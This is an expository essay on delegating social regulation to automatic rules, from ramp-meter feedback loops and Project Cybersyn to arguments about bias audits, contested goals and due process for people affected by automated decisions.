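# Automatic regulation of society: when to delegate it, and whether people can inspect and contest it

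## What a delegated regulator is and how it works

A delegated regulator is an automatic system that keeps some part of society near a set goal without a person approving each action. Power grids, motorway entry signals and pensions that rise or fall by formula depend on such systems, as do some of the schemes that cut a claimant's benefit or suspend a user's account on an online platform. Many are old and use simple arithmetic, while others use machine learning. People choose the goal and write the rule, but the system makes each individual decision, such as how long a light stays red or how much pensions increase this year.

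A clear example of a delegated regulator is the ramp meter, a traffic light on a slip road that lets vehicles join the motorway one or a few at a time to keep the main carriageway below the density at which traffic breaks down. Throughout the rush hour, a detector in the road and a short formula set the length of each red light, without an official choosing it. *Feed-forward ALINEA* (Frejo and De Schutter, 2019) describes one such formula, ALINEA, as the most widely deployed ramp-metering strategy.

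In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung called the wider class *algorithmic regulation*, a phrase the publisher Tim O'Reilly had introduced four years earlier. Her definition covers decision-making systems that regulate an activity to manage risk or alter behaviour. Such a system continually collects data from the activity and uses them to compute its current state. The system then adjusts its own operation, or prompts somebody to adjust it, to reach a preset goal. Yeung sorts these systems into eight forms according to whether the standard of behaviour is fixed or adaptive, whether the monitoring uses historic data or predictions, and whether the system carries out the response itself or recommends one to a person.

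A delegated regulator belongs to the half of that scheme in which the response is automatic, though the boundary between the halves is blurred. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, discuss security systems that flag a traveller for scrutiny by a human officer. The officer decides whether to search, but the system flags the traveller automatically, and the flag already causes the traveller inconvenience and anxiety.

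In another respect, the term is broader than Yeung's, which is mainly concerned with large, real-time data systems. A delegated regulator needs only a goal, a measurement and a rule, so a formula that runs once a year qualifies. Coordination without a goal does not. *Algorithmic governance* (Katzenbach and Ulbricht, 2019) distinguishes regulation, which is intentional and directed at a goal, from governance, which also includes unintended coordination. For example, a traffic jam that leads drivers to leave home later coordinates them, but nobody set it up to do so.

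### The feedback loop

Every delegated regulator runs a feedback loop in which it takes a measurement, compares it with the target, acts, and measures again. *ALINEA* (Papageorgiou, Hadj-Salem and Blosseville, 1991) describes this loop for a slip road on the Paris ring road.

The target is the measurable condition the regulator is meant to maintain. In Paris, the target was 29 per cent occupancy just past the slip road, the level at which the motorway carries the most traffic. Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is over the detector.

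Occupancy shows which way to correct, which a count of passing vehicles alone cannot do because the same count can come from light traffic moving fast or dense traffic crawling. Occupancy is still a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, which is presumably to get home without sitting in a jam.

The rule turns the reading into an action:

new release rate = previous release rate + K × (target occupancy − measured occupancy)

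K is the correction strength, which engineers call gain. It sets the size of the response to a given deviation. Papageorgiou and colleagues found that 70 vehicles an hour for each percentage point worked well. If the detector reads 32 per cent against a target of 29, the formula cuts the release rate by 210 vehicles an hour. If the detector reads 27, it adds 140. The signal converts the new rate into seconds of green, and the cycle starts over.

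An engineer could instead measure the traffic approaching from upstream, subtract it from the road's capacity and release the difference. This is like heating a house according to a thermometer outside the window, whereas feedback is like using a thermometer in the room. Calculating from the outside temperature works only as well as the model of the house. Papageorgiou and colleagues preferred feedback because it tolerates errors in the model, unmeasured disturbances and even faulty equipment. The Paris signals missed the ordered volume by about 180 vehicles an hour on average, but in their analysis the loop compensates for a constant error of that kind because it keeps adjusting the orders while occupancy is off target. Frank (2018) argues more generally in *Control Theory Tutorial* that someone with a complete and accurate model of a system would not need feedback.

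ALINEA has one target, but the people who install it usually have other aims too. In a regulator like this, those aims often become limits on what the main rule may do. A rule based only on motorway traffic could hold so many cars on the slip road that the queue blocked the street behind it. The Paris installation therefore had minimum green times and suspended the formula when the queue threatened to block the surface streets.

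The fast loop sits inside a slower one, in which people review what the regulator has done over months or years and revise the rule itself. For example, Minnesota's engineers switched from measuring flow to measuring density. *Development of the Next Generation Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm* (Geroliminis, Srivistava and Michalopoulos, 2011) justified the change on the ground that the critical density is more stable than the capacity. The fast loop could not have produced that revision, because it detects only the gap between the reading and the target, not whether it is measuring the right quantity.

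Machine learning complicates this division of labour. Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Algorithmic Regulation* that newer systems differ from older regulatory controls partly because the algorithm does much of the updating itself, in ways an outside observer cannot follow. The algorithm then does part of what periodic reviews used to do, and there may be no meeting, memo or vote to record the change.

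### Correction strength and delay

A regulator with a sensible target and an honest measurement can still make things worse if it corrects too hard on old information. Let e(t) be the deviation from the target in period t, and let k be the share of the measured deviation that one correction removes. If the reading is current, what remains in the next period is

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t) = (1 − k) e(t)

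The deviation is multiplied by 1 − k each period. It shrinks toward zero when that factor is between −1 and 1, so when k is between 0 and 2. If k = 1, a single correction removes the whole deviation. If k is between 1 and 2, the regulator overshoots, but by less each time.

Now let the reading be one period old. The correction answers the deviation as it was, while the deviation has moved on:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−1)

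This version settles only when k lies between 0 and 1. Substituting e(t) = zᵗ into its equation gives z² − z + k = 0, whose two roots multiply to k. When k exceeds 1/4, the roots are a complex pair, each of size √k, so the deviation swings back and forth, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k per period. The swings shrink when k is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

Take k = 1.2, a system that sits on target until a disturbance pushes it 40 units off, and no disturbance after that.

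| Period | Deviation with a current reading | Deviation with a reading one period old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | −8 | 40 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −8 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −56 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −46.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 76.5 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −102.1 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 133.3 |

With a current reading, the deviation settles within three or four periods. With the late reading, the regulator overcorrects between periods 2 and 3. The deviation has already fallen to −8, slightly past the target, but the latest available reading still shows 40, so the regulator subtracts another 48. It then keeps reacting to the effects of its own earlier corrections, and by period 12 the original deviation of 40 has grown to 133. The rule is the same in both columns, and no part of the system has failed. Halving or doubling the target would not prevent the growth, but a weaker correction would. At k = 0.5, the deviation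 with the late reading runs 40, 40, 20, 0, −10, −10, −5, 0, 2.5 and settles.

Frank shows the same trade-off for a system that corrects continuously. The stronger the correction, the shorter the delay that makes the system unstable. At a correction strength of 5, a delay of 0.25 time units produces oscillations that fade, but a delay of 0.33 makes the system unstable.

On real roads, the delay comes mostly from distance. Frejo and De Schutter simulated a motorway with the ramp meter seven kilometres upstream of the bottleneck. A change at the signal takes 3.8 minutes to reach the bottleneck at 110 kilometres an hour and 10.5 minutes at 40, while the formula sets a new rate every minute. ALINEA performs poorly in this layout. Their remedy was to monitor the traffic approaching the bottleneck and lower the target whenever it exceeded what the bottleneck could carry. This relies on a forecast,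 which brings back some of the dependence on a model that feedback was supposed to remove. A regulator that works from annual statistics must also choose between delayed feedback and a forecast, but with longer delays.

### Requisite variety

Another limit concerns how many different things a regulator can do. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety, and derived it from a simple game. A disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator picks a column in reply, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose that any one reply, used against different disturbances, always leads to different outcomes. Then with nine possible disturbances and three possible replies, even the cleverest player cannot get the outcomes down to fewer than three. Two replies can at best halve the variety of outcomes and three can cut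 it to a third. On a logarithmic scale,

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

This is a fact about tables and, as Ashby insisted, does not depend on experiment, so no new device or faster computer can overcome it. In the book's example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and light needs a camera with at least twenty settings if all the negatives are to come out alike.

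Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that a regulator has to deal only with the disturbances that the system's buffer doesn't absorb. People often quote the law without this qualification, as if a regulator always needed as many responses as the world has disturbances. A bacterium gets by with two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

A ramp meter also manages with one control, the rate at which it releases cars. It cannot clear a crash or open another lane, but this is tolerable because most disturbances on a motorway differ in amount, and the meter can vary its response in the same way. The law becomes a problem when a regulator with two or three responses faces cases that differ in kind. For example, a benefit system that could only pay or withhold would treat some people alike when their circumstances called for different treatment, whatever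 its designers intended.

The designers can give such a system more responses, keep the awkward cases away from it, or pass them to a person who can do more than pay or withhold. But extra responses are no use by themselves. Ashby also showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. If no data field distinguishes a claimant who forgot an appointment from one who was in hospital, the regulator cannot treat them differently.

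### Action, rule and target

A driver stuck at a ramp meter's red light on a slip road might object to the action (this light has held me for six minutes), the rule (the meter should switch off once the motorway is jammed anyway) or the target (the road authority should not put the speed of through traffic ahead of the people who live near the junction). Replying that the meter worked as designed may answer the complaint about the six minutes, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the target.

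Different parties are usually responsible for these levels. Ashby's diagrams add a controller who chooses the target that the regulator pursues. A better regulator gives the controller more complete control over the outcome, so it matters more who sets the target. Papageorgiou and colleagues also left ALINEA's target to an operator or a higher-level system, either of which could change it at any moment.

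In *Places to Intervene in a System*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows (1999) ranked twelve ways of changing a system by their effect. She put numbers and parameters last, as the least effective. The length of delays and the strength of feedback ranked somewhat higher, the rules higher still, and the goal third from the top. Meadows offered the list as work in progress, and it is based on judgement rather than measurement. It suggests why an argument about a target can go wrong, because moving the Paris figure from 29 to 27 per cent changes only a number, while deciding that the signals should serve local streets first would change the goal.

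An override lets a person stop or reverse an automatic action, and it normally affects only that action. *Ramp Meters*, a manual page for Minnesota's traffic-control software, IRIS, describes how an operator can lock a meter on or off after selecting a reason. A lock that holds the meter on because of an incident expires after 30 minutes, but a lock that keeps it off stays until somebody removes it. The formula is the same after either lock ends.

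### Four ways of seeing into a regulator

People who want a "transparent" regulator may mean any of several things, and a system can offer one without the others.

*Inspectability* is the degree to which outsiders can find out what a regulator does, by what rule and with what effect. Outsiders can readily find out the rule that Minnesota's ramp meters follow. IRIS's *Density Adaptive Metering* gives the desired density as 33.3 vehicles per lane-mile, which is 90 per cent of the level at which flow is likely to break down. It also explains how each new rate follows from the rate 30 seconds earlier, and gives the limits that keep a queue from growing too long. A patient reader with the detector readings could recalculate a meter's behaviour from that page.

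An *explanation* is an account of why the system reached a particular decision. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Ramp meters* explains that a meter may run fast while the motorway is at a crawl because too many vehicles are waiting on the ramp and the queue would otherwise back up on to local streets. This explains a type of case. A full explanation of one driver's wait would include the limit that applied on that ramp at that minute. Few drivers would want that much detail, but somebody who has lost an income because of an automated decision might.

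*Observability* is continuing access to data on a system's behaviour and effects, whether or not anyone knows its inner workings. Users of the IRIS software can query a ramp meter's status and the number of greens it has shown. Someone who had never read the formula could collect those counts for a year and learn a good deal about where it holds traffic back. If only the operator can query such data, the system is not observable to anyone else.

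*Contestability* is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision or rule and have it changed. *Correspondence of Ted Volk*, a file in Minnesota's legislative library, contains a proposal that a ramp meter should stop once traffic at the mouth of the ramp is already slow. It also contains an engineer's reply that the system works over a wide area, so conditions at one ramp are not enough to decide whether its meter should stop. The reply gives reasons, but that alone does not provide contestability. Minnesota's drivers came closer to it as a group when MnDOT introduced new timing in 2002 that capped waits, after a survey in which 70 per cent of respondents supported modifying the system.

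A formal procedure may also not be enough to let people contest a system. Ulbricht and Yeung report research on systems that screen air passengers and bank transfers for security agencies, where redress procedures exist but the systems remain very hard to contest in practice.

### Flows and persons

A ramp meter regulates the flow of traffic onto a highway. It counts vehicles without recording who is in them, so it makes no decisions about named individuals. If it measures traffic wrongly, a few dozen people lose a minute or two, and the next reading corrects the rate. The burden can still fall unevenly, since the same commuters may wait at the same slow ramp every morning.

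Other delegated regulators act on identified people. In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) treat the automatic delivery of rewards and penalties to individuals as the essence of proposals for regulating society by algorithm. Such a system has to identify each person, store information about them and usually compute some kind of score. A ride-hailing company can regulate both flows and individuals. Its app balances the supply of cars against demand across a city, and it can also exclude a particular driver. Ulbricht and Yeung describe how close measurement and the constant threat of exclusion leave Uber's drivers little discretion.

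The loop works differently in the two settings. On the road, measuring again is enough to correct most errors, because the regulator measures the same thing that went wrong. A benefit agency might aim to keep wrongful payments below 3 per cent of the total and meet that target every month, while cutting off some people who had done nothing wrong. Those mistakes do not show up in the measured figure, so the regulator will not detect and correct them unless somebody reopens the individual file, through an appeal or a check by an official.

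## The case for handing regulation to an automatic rule

Advocates of automatic regulation argue that there are far too many cases for a person to decide each one, even if that might seem safer because an automatic system may never notice its mistakes about individuals. They add that officials are flawed too, because they go back on promises and can be biased in ways nobody can prove.

### Beer and the nervous system

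Stafford Beer, a British consultant, built a theory of management on the argument that there are too many decisions for people to consider each one. He worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he modelled a large organisation on the human nervous system. A sleeper pulls back a prodded leg without waking, and the body keeps its temperature steady without conscious attention. Beer thought that a firm would soon come to a standstill if its senior managers had to think about every small decision.

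In Beer's account, each level of the nervous system checks the signals that reach it. If it can deal with a signal, it acts and reports this to the level above. Otherwise it passes the signal up, sometimes condensed. It also keeps a record in case a higher level needs the details later. Very little reaches the conscious brain. A filter that blocks trivia can also block an emergency, so the body has a separate alarm route that alerts the brain when something serious happens. Beer illustrates the danger with Archimedes, who by tradition died because he was too absorbed in his mathematics to notice a soldier asking his name.

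In an organisation built this way, the people at the top deal only with what no one else can settle, and the people below are free to act within agreed limits. The idea also appealed to people whose politics were far from Beer's socialism. Hancock (2024), in *Spontaneity and Control*, quotes a diary entry in which Beer wrote that the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek had heard him lecture in 1960 and found the approach a revelation. Hancock argues that both men believed people cannot understand the forces that order an economy. Hayek took this as a reason to let prices coordinate the economy, while Beer wanted to design institutions that would correct themselves.

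Beer did not think a machine could simply take over every local control. In factories he had found foremen who kept production steady by telephoning each other or meeting for tea, outside the official lines of reporting. In one case, a department's productivity fell as stock built up in another department twenty miles away. The adjustment took about one eight-hour shift, but a team of scientists needed at least three days to obtain the same figures. Beer warned that full automation would cut such links, because computers do not form informal contacts as the foremen had.

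### Project Cybersyn

Beer got the chance to try his model on a national scale in Chile. Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over companies faster than it could learn to manage them. According to the historian Eden Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, it had taken over more than 150 by the end of 1971, including twelve of the country's twenty largest. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, CORFO, asked Beer for advice. The result was Project Cybersyn, which ran until the military coup of September 1973.

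Engineers visited the plants, drew flow charts of their production and chose about five figures to track at each, such as energy use, raw materials or the share of workers absent. Each plant sent its figures once a day by telex, a system of linked teleprinters, for processing on the project's one mainframe computer. Software called Cyberstride compared each figure with the plant's capability and potential. It also applied a new statistical forecasting method to each series of readings, to classify unusual ones as a passing error, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend. The software discarded readings within the normal range and issued an alert for the rest.

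At first, only the affected enterprise's management was to receive the alert. Management would have a set time to fix the problem, which the engineers were supposed to agree with the workers' committee separately for each figure. If the figure was still abnormal when the time ran out, the system would alert the next level up, continuing through the sector and the branch of industry to the minister. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if an alert ever got that far. The enterprise had the first chance to deal with its trouble but could not hide it for long. Whoever set the recovery time also decided how independent the enterprise would be, and Beer called this work "designing freedom".

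This timed escalation was the part of Cybersyn closest to a delegated regulator, because it would have acted without anyone's approval. Otherwise, the software could report a problem at a cement works, but managers and officials had to find the cause and decide what to do.

In practice, the staff did not follow the escalation procedure. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean software team, told Medina that his office processed the figures that came in each afternoon and sent the results straight to the control room at CORFO, without notifying the individual managers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022), quotes a passage from Medina's book in which the staff alerted the enterprise, the telex room and one of the project's directors at the same time. The accounts differ on whether the enterprise was told, but in both of them the centre knew at once and the enterprise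 lost its grace period. The staff removed this protection of local autonomy without rewriting the software, by sending a message sooner than the design allowed.

The information was also late. Espejo, one of the project's leaders, recalls in his memoir *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data and reports took a few days to arrive, which the team called "almost real time". Shalizi concludes that the delay defeated Cyberstride's purpose of catching problems early and gave busy managers little reason to keep sending figures.

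Sources disagree about how much of the economy took part. Beer wrote that about 70 per cent of the "socio-industrial economy", some 400 enterprises, was operating the system by around the end of 1972. Medina gives 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, just over a hundred enterprises, for May 1973. The figures may measure different things, perhaps telex connections in one case and regular statistical monitoring in the other. Medina's is the safer guide to how far the monitoring spread, because it is both lower and later.

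Cybersyn is best known for its operations room, a hexagonal space with seven chairs and large buttons in the armrests. The buttons called up slides, and designers had to draw every chart on the slides by hand. Beer recorded that the room was in experimental working order in January 1973, but according to Medina it never went into service. A simulator of the Chilean economy produced trial runs, but its team was unwilling to rely on them.

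The telex network was useful, though for a different purpose. In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike meant to bring the economy to a halt. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how officials used the network to find out which roads were open and to send trucks, fuel and raw materials where they were most needed. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. People read the messages and made the decisions, apparently without help from the statistical filter. The episode is good evidence that fast communication is useful, but Beer's larger claim, that an economy could regulate itself and need its leaders' intervention only in exceptional cases, was never properly tested.

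### O'Reilly's four conditions

Forty years later, the publisher Tim O'Reilly made a similar case from Silicon Valley. The critic Evgeny Morozov, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, said that O'Reilly's vision was far from Beer's socialism but relied on the same cybernetic principle.

O'Reilly was already using the phrase "algorithmic regulation" in a 2011 post, which Tim McCormick reproduces. The post concerned a $7.6 billion American programme to help homeowners avoid foreclosure. In eighteen months, the programme had reached about 7,500 homeowners, while banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million homes. O'Reilly thought the government should have set a target for how many mortgages to relieve and left the banks to reach it. The regulator would then have tested the outcome instead of managing the process.

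He worked this out in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* (2013), a chapter of the collection *Beyond Transparency*. Successful regulation of this kind, he wrote, meets four conditions:

1. The people in charge deeply understand the outcome they want.
2. They measure in real time whether they are getting it.
3. Algorithms make adjustments as new data arrive.
4. People periodically examine whether the algorithms themselves are correct and working as expected.

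In O'Reilly's proposal, laws would state goals, rights and limits in broad terms and might stand for generations. Regulations would be more like software, "a constantly updated toolset" for reaching the goals in the law. O'Reilly contrasted Google with the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. When Google discovers a new kind of spam, it changes its rules to limit the effect of that spam, whoever is using it. The commission already had models that flagged hedge funds with suspiciously good results, but each flag led to a long investigation of a single firm.

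His best example from government was the central bank. He observed that most people accept its power over the money supply, even when they disagree with its decisions, because its aims are clear, its data are public and it adjusts its policy when it misses those aims. His example from business was ride-hailing, where passengers rate their drivers and the company drops drivers with poor ratings. He thought this ensured good service better than any amount of government regulation.

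Both examples fall short of the scheme they illustrate. A committee sets American interest rates by vote, so the central bank's example shows that people will accept regulation by feedback, but not that they will accept it from a machine. The bank's aims are also less clear than O'Reilly suggests, since Congress has asked it for both stable prices and maximum employment, and a measure that serves one can hurt the other. The ride-hailing companies do act on ratings automatically, but a rating is a proxy that covers only what a passenger notices, such as a rude driver or a dirty car. It leaves out what the driver earns and whether wheelchair users can get a ride. O'Reilly's evidence that ratings work better was the experience of the services' users, the people the ratings serve.

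O'Reilly's chapter also warns that officials may find new uses for data collected for another purpose, and that a system that tracks speed also tracks location. He wanted the data to be auditable and, where possible, open to the public. He also wanted checks against the original goal as well as against the rules. The periodic review matters most here. The other three conditions describe only an ordinary feedback loop, as Cristianini and Scantamburlo point out, and without the review nobody would check that loop's target. Medina finds that Cybersyn fitted O'Reilly's scheme well except for this review, which its creators had little opportunity to carry out before the coup.

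### Rules and discretion

Economists also prefer a rule because people anticipate what an official will do. As a result, even an official with a clear aim, good data and the best intentions can do worse than a fixed rule. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), with inflation as one example.

Suppose that unemployment is normally 6 per cent and that inflation lowers it only when it takes people by surprise:

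unemployment = 6 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

The central bank would like 4 per cent unemployment and no inflation. It tries to minimise a loss that grows with the distance from both:

loss = (unemployment − 4)² + ¼ × inflation²

If the bank promises zero inflation and everyone believes it, the bank does best by breaking the promise. Its loss is smallest when inflation is 2 per cent plus half of what people expect, so when they expect zero, it chooses 2 per cent. People then expect 2 per cent the next time, and the bank chooses 3. The process stops only when people expect 4 per cent and get it.

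| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trust the promise and the bank keeps it | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The bank breaks the promise once | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| People have learned what to expect | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| The bank returns to zero, but nobody believes it | 4 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

A bank that is free to choose the best policy each year ends up with a loss of 8, compared with 4 for a bank that cannot break its promise. Unemployment is the same in both cases, so the freedom only adds inflation. The free bank cannot easily start keeping the promise, because doing so while people still expect 4 per cent inflation would push unemployment to 8 per cent.

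The same reasoning applies outside money. Kydland and Prescott also described a government that doesn't want houses built on a flood plain and says it will not protect any that are. Once the houses are there, protecting them is the sensible thing to do, and people build because they foresee this.

The argument supports binding a regulator to a policy in advance, and automation is only one way to do that. A constitution can have the same effect, and so can an independent official with a reputation to protect. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might legislate rules, with changes taking effect only after a delay of perhaps two years. They preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. Automation strengthens the commitment if switching the system off is difficult or embarrassing. If a minister can quietly suspend it, people will expect that too.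 This reason for a fixed rule applies only where people act in advance on a forecast of what the regulator will do.

### Testing a rule for bias

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, makes another argument, based on what an investigator can find out after a decision. When an employer turns down a qualified applicant who suspects discrimination, the manager responsible may lie about the reason or may not know it. A court then has to infer the motive from limited evidence.

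If an algorithm ranked the applicants, the investigator has more evidence to examine. People chose the data it learned from, the outcome it predicts and the facts it takes into account, and each of those choices can leave a record. The investigator can also run experiments. For example, if a benefit agency uses a score to pick claims for a fraud check, an auditor could resubmit 10,000 old claims with only the claimant's country of birth changed, and count how many scores cross the threshold. If the system does not use country of birth, the auditor can look for a stand-in such as postcode, and compare how often the checks find fraud in each group. The auditor could not test an official this way, because officials get tired, remember earlier files and behave better when they know that somebody is watching.

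Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an investigator can query a model at will, even if it is so complex that neither reading its code nor analysing it mathematically shows what it will do. They add that this benefit depends on rules that make the model's owners keep records and open them to investigators. Without such rules, an algorithm may be harder to challenge than a manager, whom a lawyer can at least cross-examine. Opening the records conflicts with the secrecy described in O'Reilly's chapter, where search engines and card companies hide their methods so that cheats cannot exploit them. A regulator in the same position would have to give auditors access that it denies to the public.

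In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that American agencies could make considerable use of machine learning within existing constitutional and administrative law. On due process, for example, courts weigh the risk of a wrong decision, and an agency can estimate an algorithm's error rate from past cases, whereas few agencies know the error rate of their own staff. Coglianese and Lehr also argued that a legislature would not be handing its power to a machine, because people have to give a learning algorithm its objective in mathematical form.

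A prejudiced algorithm is easier to detect and repair than a prejudiced caseworker, but it can do more harm before it is fixed because it handles every claim in the country. If one caseworker in a thousand is prejudiced, most claimants never meet that caseworker. The algorithm's advantage therefore depends on somebody testing it for prejudice early.

### When people disagree about the goal

The main objection is that an automatic rule needs an objective in mathematical form, but many public goals are in dispute, and a system cannot keep society near a target that people have not agreed on. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, is the classic statement of this objection. It distinguishes "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, from the "wicked" problems of social policy. A wicked problem has no neutral description, because any description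 already favours a remedy. If street crime comes from too few police, the answer is more police, and if it comes from poverty, the answer is something else. A wicked problem also has no final test of success, because the consequences of a policy spread for years and people judge them by different values. A planner also cannot try a policy, measure the results and start over, because a motorway through a neighbourhood changes it for good.

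This threatens two of O'Reilly's conditions, the clear outcome and the periodic review, since reviewers who disagree about the purpose will disagree about whether the algorithm is working. McCormick put the objection to O'Reilly on Twitter in 2014. O'Reilly replied that failing to solve every problem is no reason to ignore techniques that solve some. McCormick then asked what the goal of an algorithm regulating San Francisco's housing would be, and his record of the exchange contains no answer. Morozov was harsher in an essay excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*. He called the programme a technocratic utopia of "politics without politics" that blames conflict on a shortage of data rather than on opposed interests and ideologies.

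Beer had met the problem much earlier. Hancock recounts that after the 1960 lecture, in which Beer proposed an artificial "brain" for an automatic factory, a doctor in the audience asked whether it wanted to be evil or good. In Chile, Beer wanted the public to have a say, so he designed a meter with a knob that people could turn anywhere between total disquiet and total satisfaction while watching a political broadcast. An electrical circuit would add up the readings and show the result in the studio. The advantage was that people did not have to answer somebody else's questions. But the total hides the disagreement that matters here, because it would be the same if half the viewers were delighted and half were furious as it would be if nobody cared.

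Defenders of automatic regulation have better answers than the meter example. O'Reilly's reply is sound, because people do agree on some goals, and a dispute over housing is no argument against filtering spam. But this reply supports his proposal only where people agree on the goal. He proposed encoding safety, health, fairness and opportunity into law as outcomes, and people disagree about what at least the last two require.

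A stronger answer is that officials have no agreed goal either. Somebody has to decide who gets a vacant flat, even if the city hasn't settled what housing policy is for. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an algorithm at least makes the trade-off visible, because its designers have to specify how much of one value to give up for another. A housing official can favour families over single people for thirty years without saying so, but a formula that does the same contains a number that opponents can find and campaign against.

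But vague laws can help people compromise. Cass Sunstein, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who disagree about principles can often still agree on particular outcomes, and that a diverse society depends on this. Legislators may pass a law that promises "fair" rents because each of them reads the word differently, and officials can then work out compromises case by case. A formula requires a specific number. Some coalitions will agree on one, and then defenders of the automatic rule can fairly say that a vote has settled the target. Others will break up over the number or leave it to whoever writes the software. If that person defines a fair rent as no more than a third of a tenant's income, residents who meant something else by fairness are overruled without a vote.

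## The case that the governed are owed reasons and a way to object

Suppose the city's formula for a fair rent were right and the software applied it without mistakes. Several legal scholars and philosophers argue that the tenants would still have a complaint if nobody could tell them how the software set their rent, or if they had nowhere to object. In their view, power over people is justified only if those people can examine the reasons for a decision and respond to them, however accurate the results are.

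The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that a legitimate process has to meet standards for both its results and its procedure, even though the two sometimes conflict. A court that considered only results could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. It could also treat everyone with respect and still do great harm if it considered only procedure.

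### When programmers make the rules

American administrative law protects people from officials in two ways. An agency that acts against one person because of that person's circumstances must give them notice and a hearing. An agency that makes a rule for everybody doesn't have to hold individual hearings, but it usually has to publish the proposal and invite comments. Two Supreme Court cases from Colorado established when a hearing is required. In 1908 the Court held that Denver property owners were entitled to a hearing over a special tax based on their particular situations, and in 1915 it held that nobody was entitled to one over an across-the-board tax.

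The legal scholar Danielle Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated benefit systems both make rules and decide individual cases, without the safeguards of either process. Programmers have to interpret a law to translate it into code, and sometimes they get it wrong. Their interpretation then applies to every claimant, so in effect they have made a new rule without public comment or the authority to make one.

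Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits software. One of these rules denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in any law. The state took two years to correct that rule. In all, the software made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

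Those were errors, and someone who cared only about accuracy would want to fix them too. A better example of an unauthorised rule is the software's question to caseworkers about whether a homeless person applying for food stamps was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy called for. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the software classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have recorded the visit wrongly, the code may exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives, or the answer about begging may have counted against her. Nobody can find out, because the system keeps no record of the rules it applied. She would be entitled to a hearing if the cause was a mistake of fact, or to a chance to comment if it was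 a new rule, but she doesn't know which to ask for.

Citron proposes to fill this gap with safeguards she calls "technological due process". Every system should keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Officials who hear appeals should learn that the software is fallible, and should explain in detail any reliance on it. Agencies should generally publish the source code and test it before launch and whenever the policy changes, using difficult invented cases written by independent policy experts. They should not automate decisions that call for judgement, such as those in which people may plead circumstances that no programmer could foresee. But officials often face pressure to choose policies that are easier to automate. Citron cites an account that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have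 been expensive to automate.

Even a faithful translation of law into code can take away people's chance to argue in court about what the law's words mean, according to the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. Suppose that a law cuts the benefit of anyone who misses an appointment "without good reason". A father who stayed at home with a sick child can argue that he had a good reason. If a judge agrees, the ruling slightly changes the law for everybody. Software with a list of five accepted reasons decides the case before he can make that argument. In *Algorithmic Regulation and the Rule of Law* (2018), Hildebrandt therefore proposed "agonistic machine learning", which would require developers and lawyers to build adversarial questioning into a system's design.

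### What people need reasons for

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions. He illustrates it with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each new item to whatever shelf has space. Unrelated goods end up side by side, so workers can find them only by following a route the software plots. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they could not keep track of the shelves without the software. Danaher fears that public decisions will become similarly hard to follow, because each step in that direction will bring a real improvement. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both.

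He thinks taxpayers must be able to scrutinise the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though not in every detail. Just knowing that the program does this isn't enough. His view still leaves a wide range in how much should be disclosed.

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2021) that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan around them and hold decision-makers to account. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a statistical model to evaluate its teachers, and it used the scores in deciding whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how anyone could justify using a measure they could not explain to evaluate people. A teacher who doesn't know what raises her score cannot work to improve it, show that it is mistaken or argue that the city is rewarding the wrong thing.

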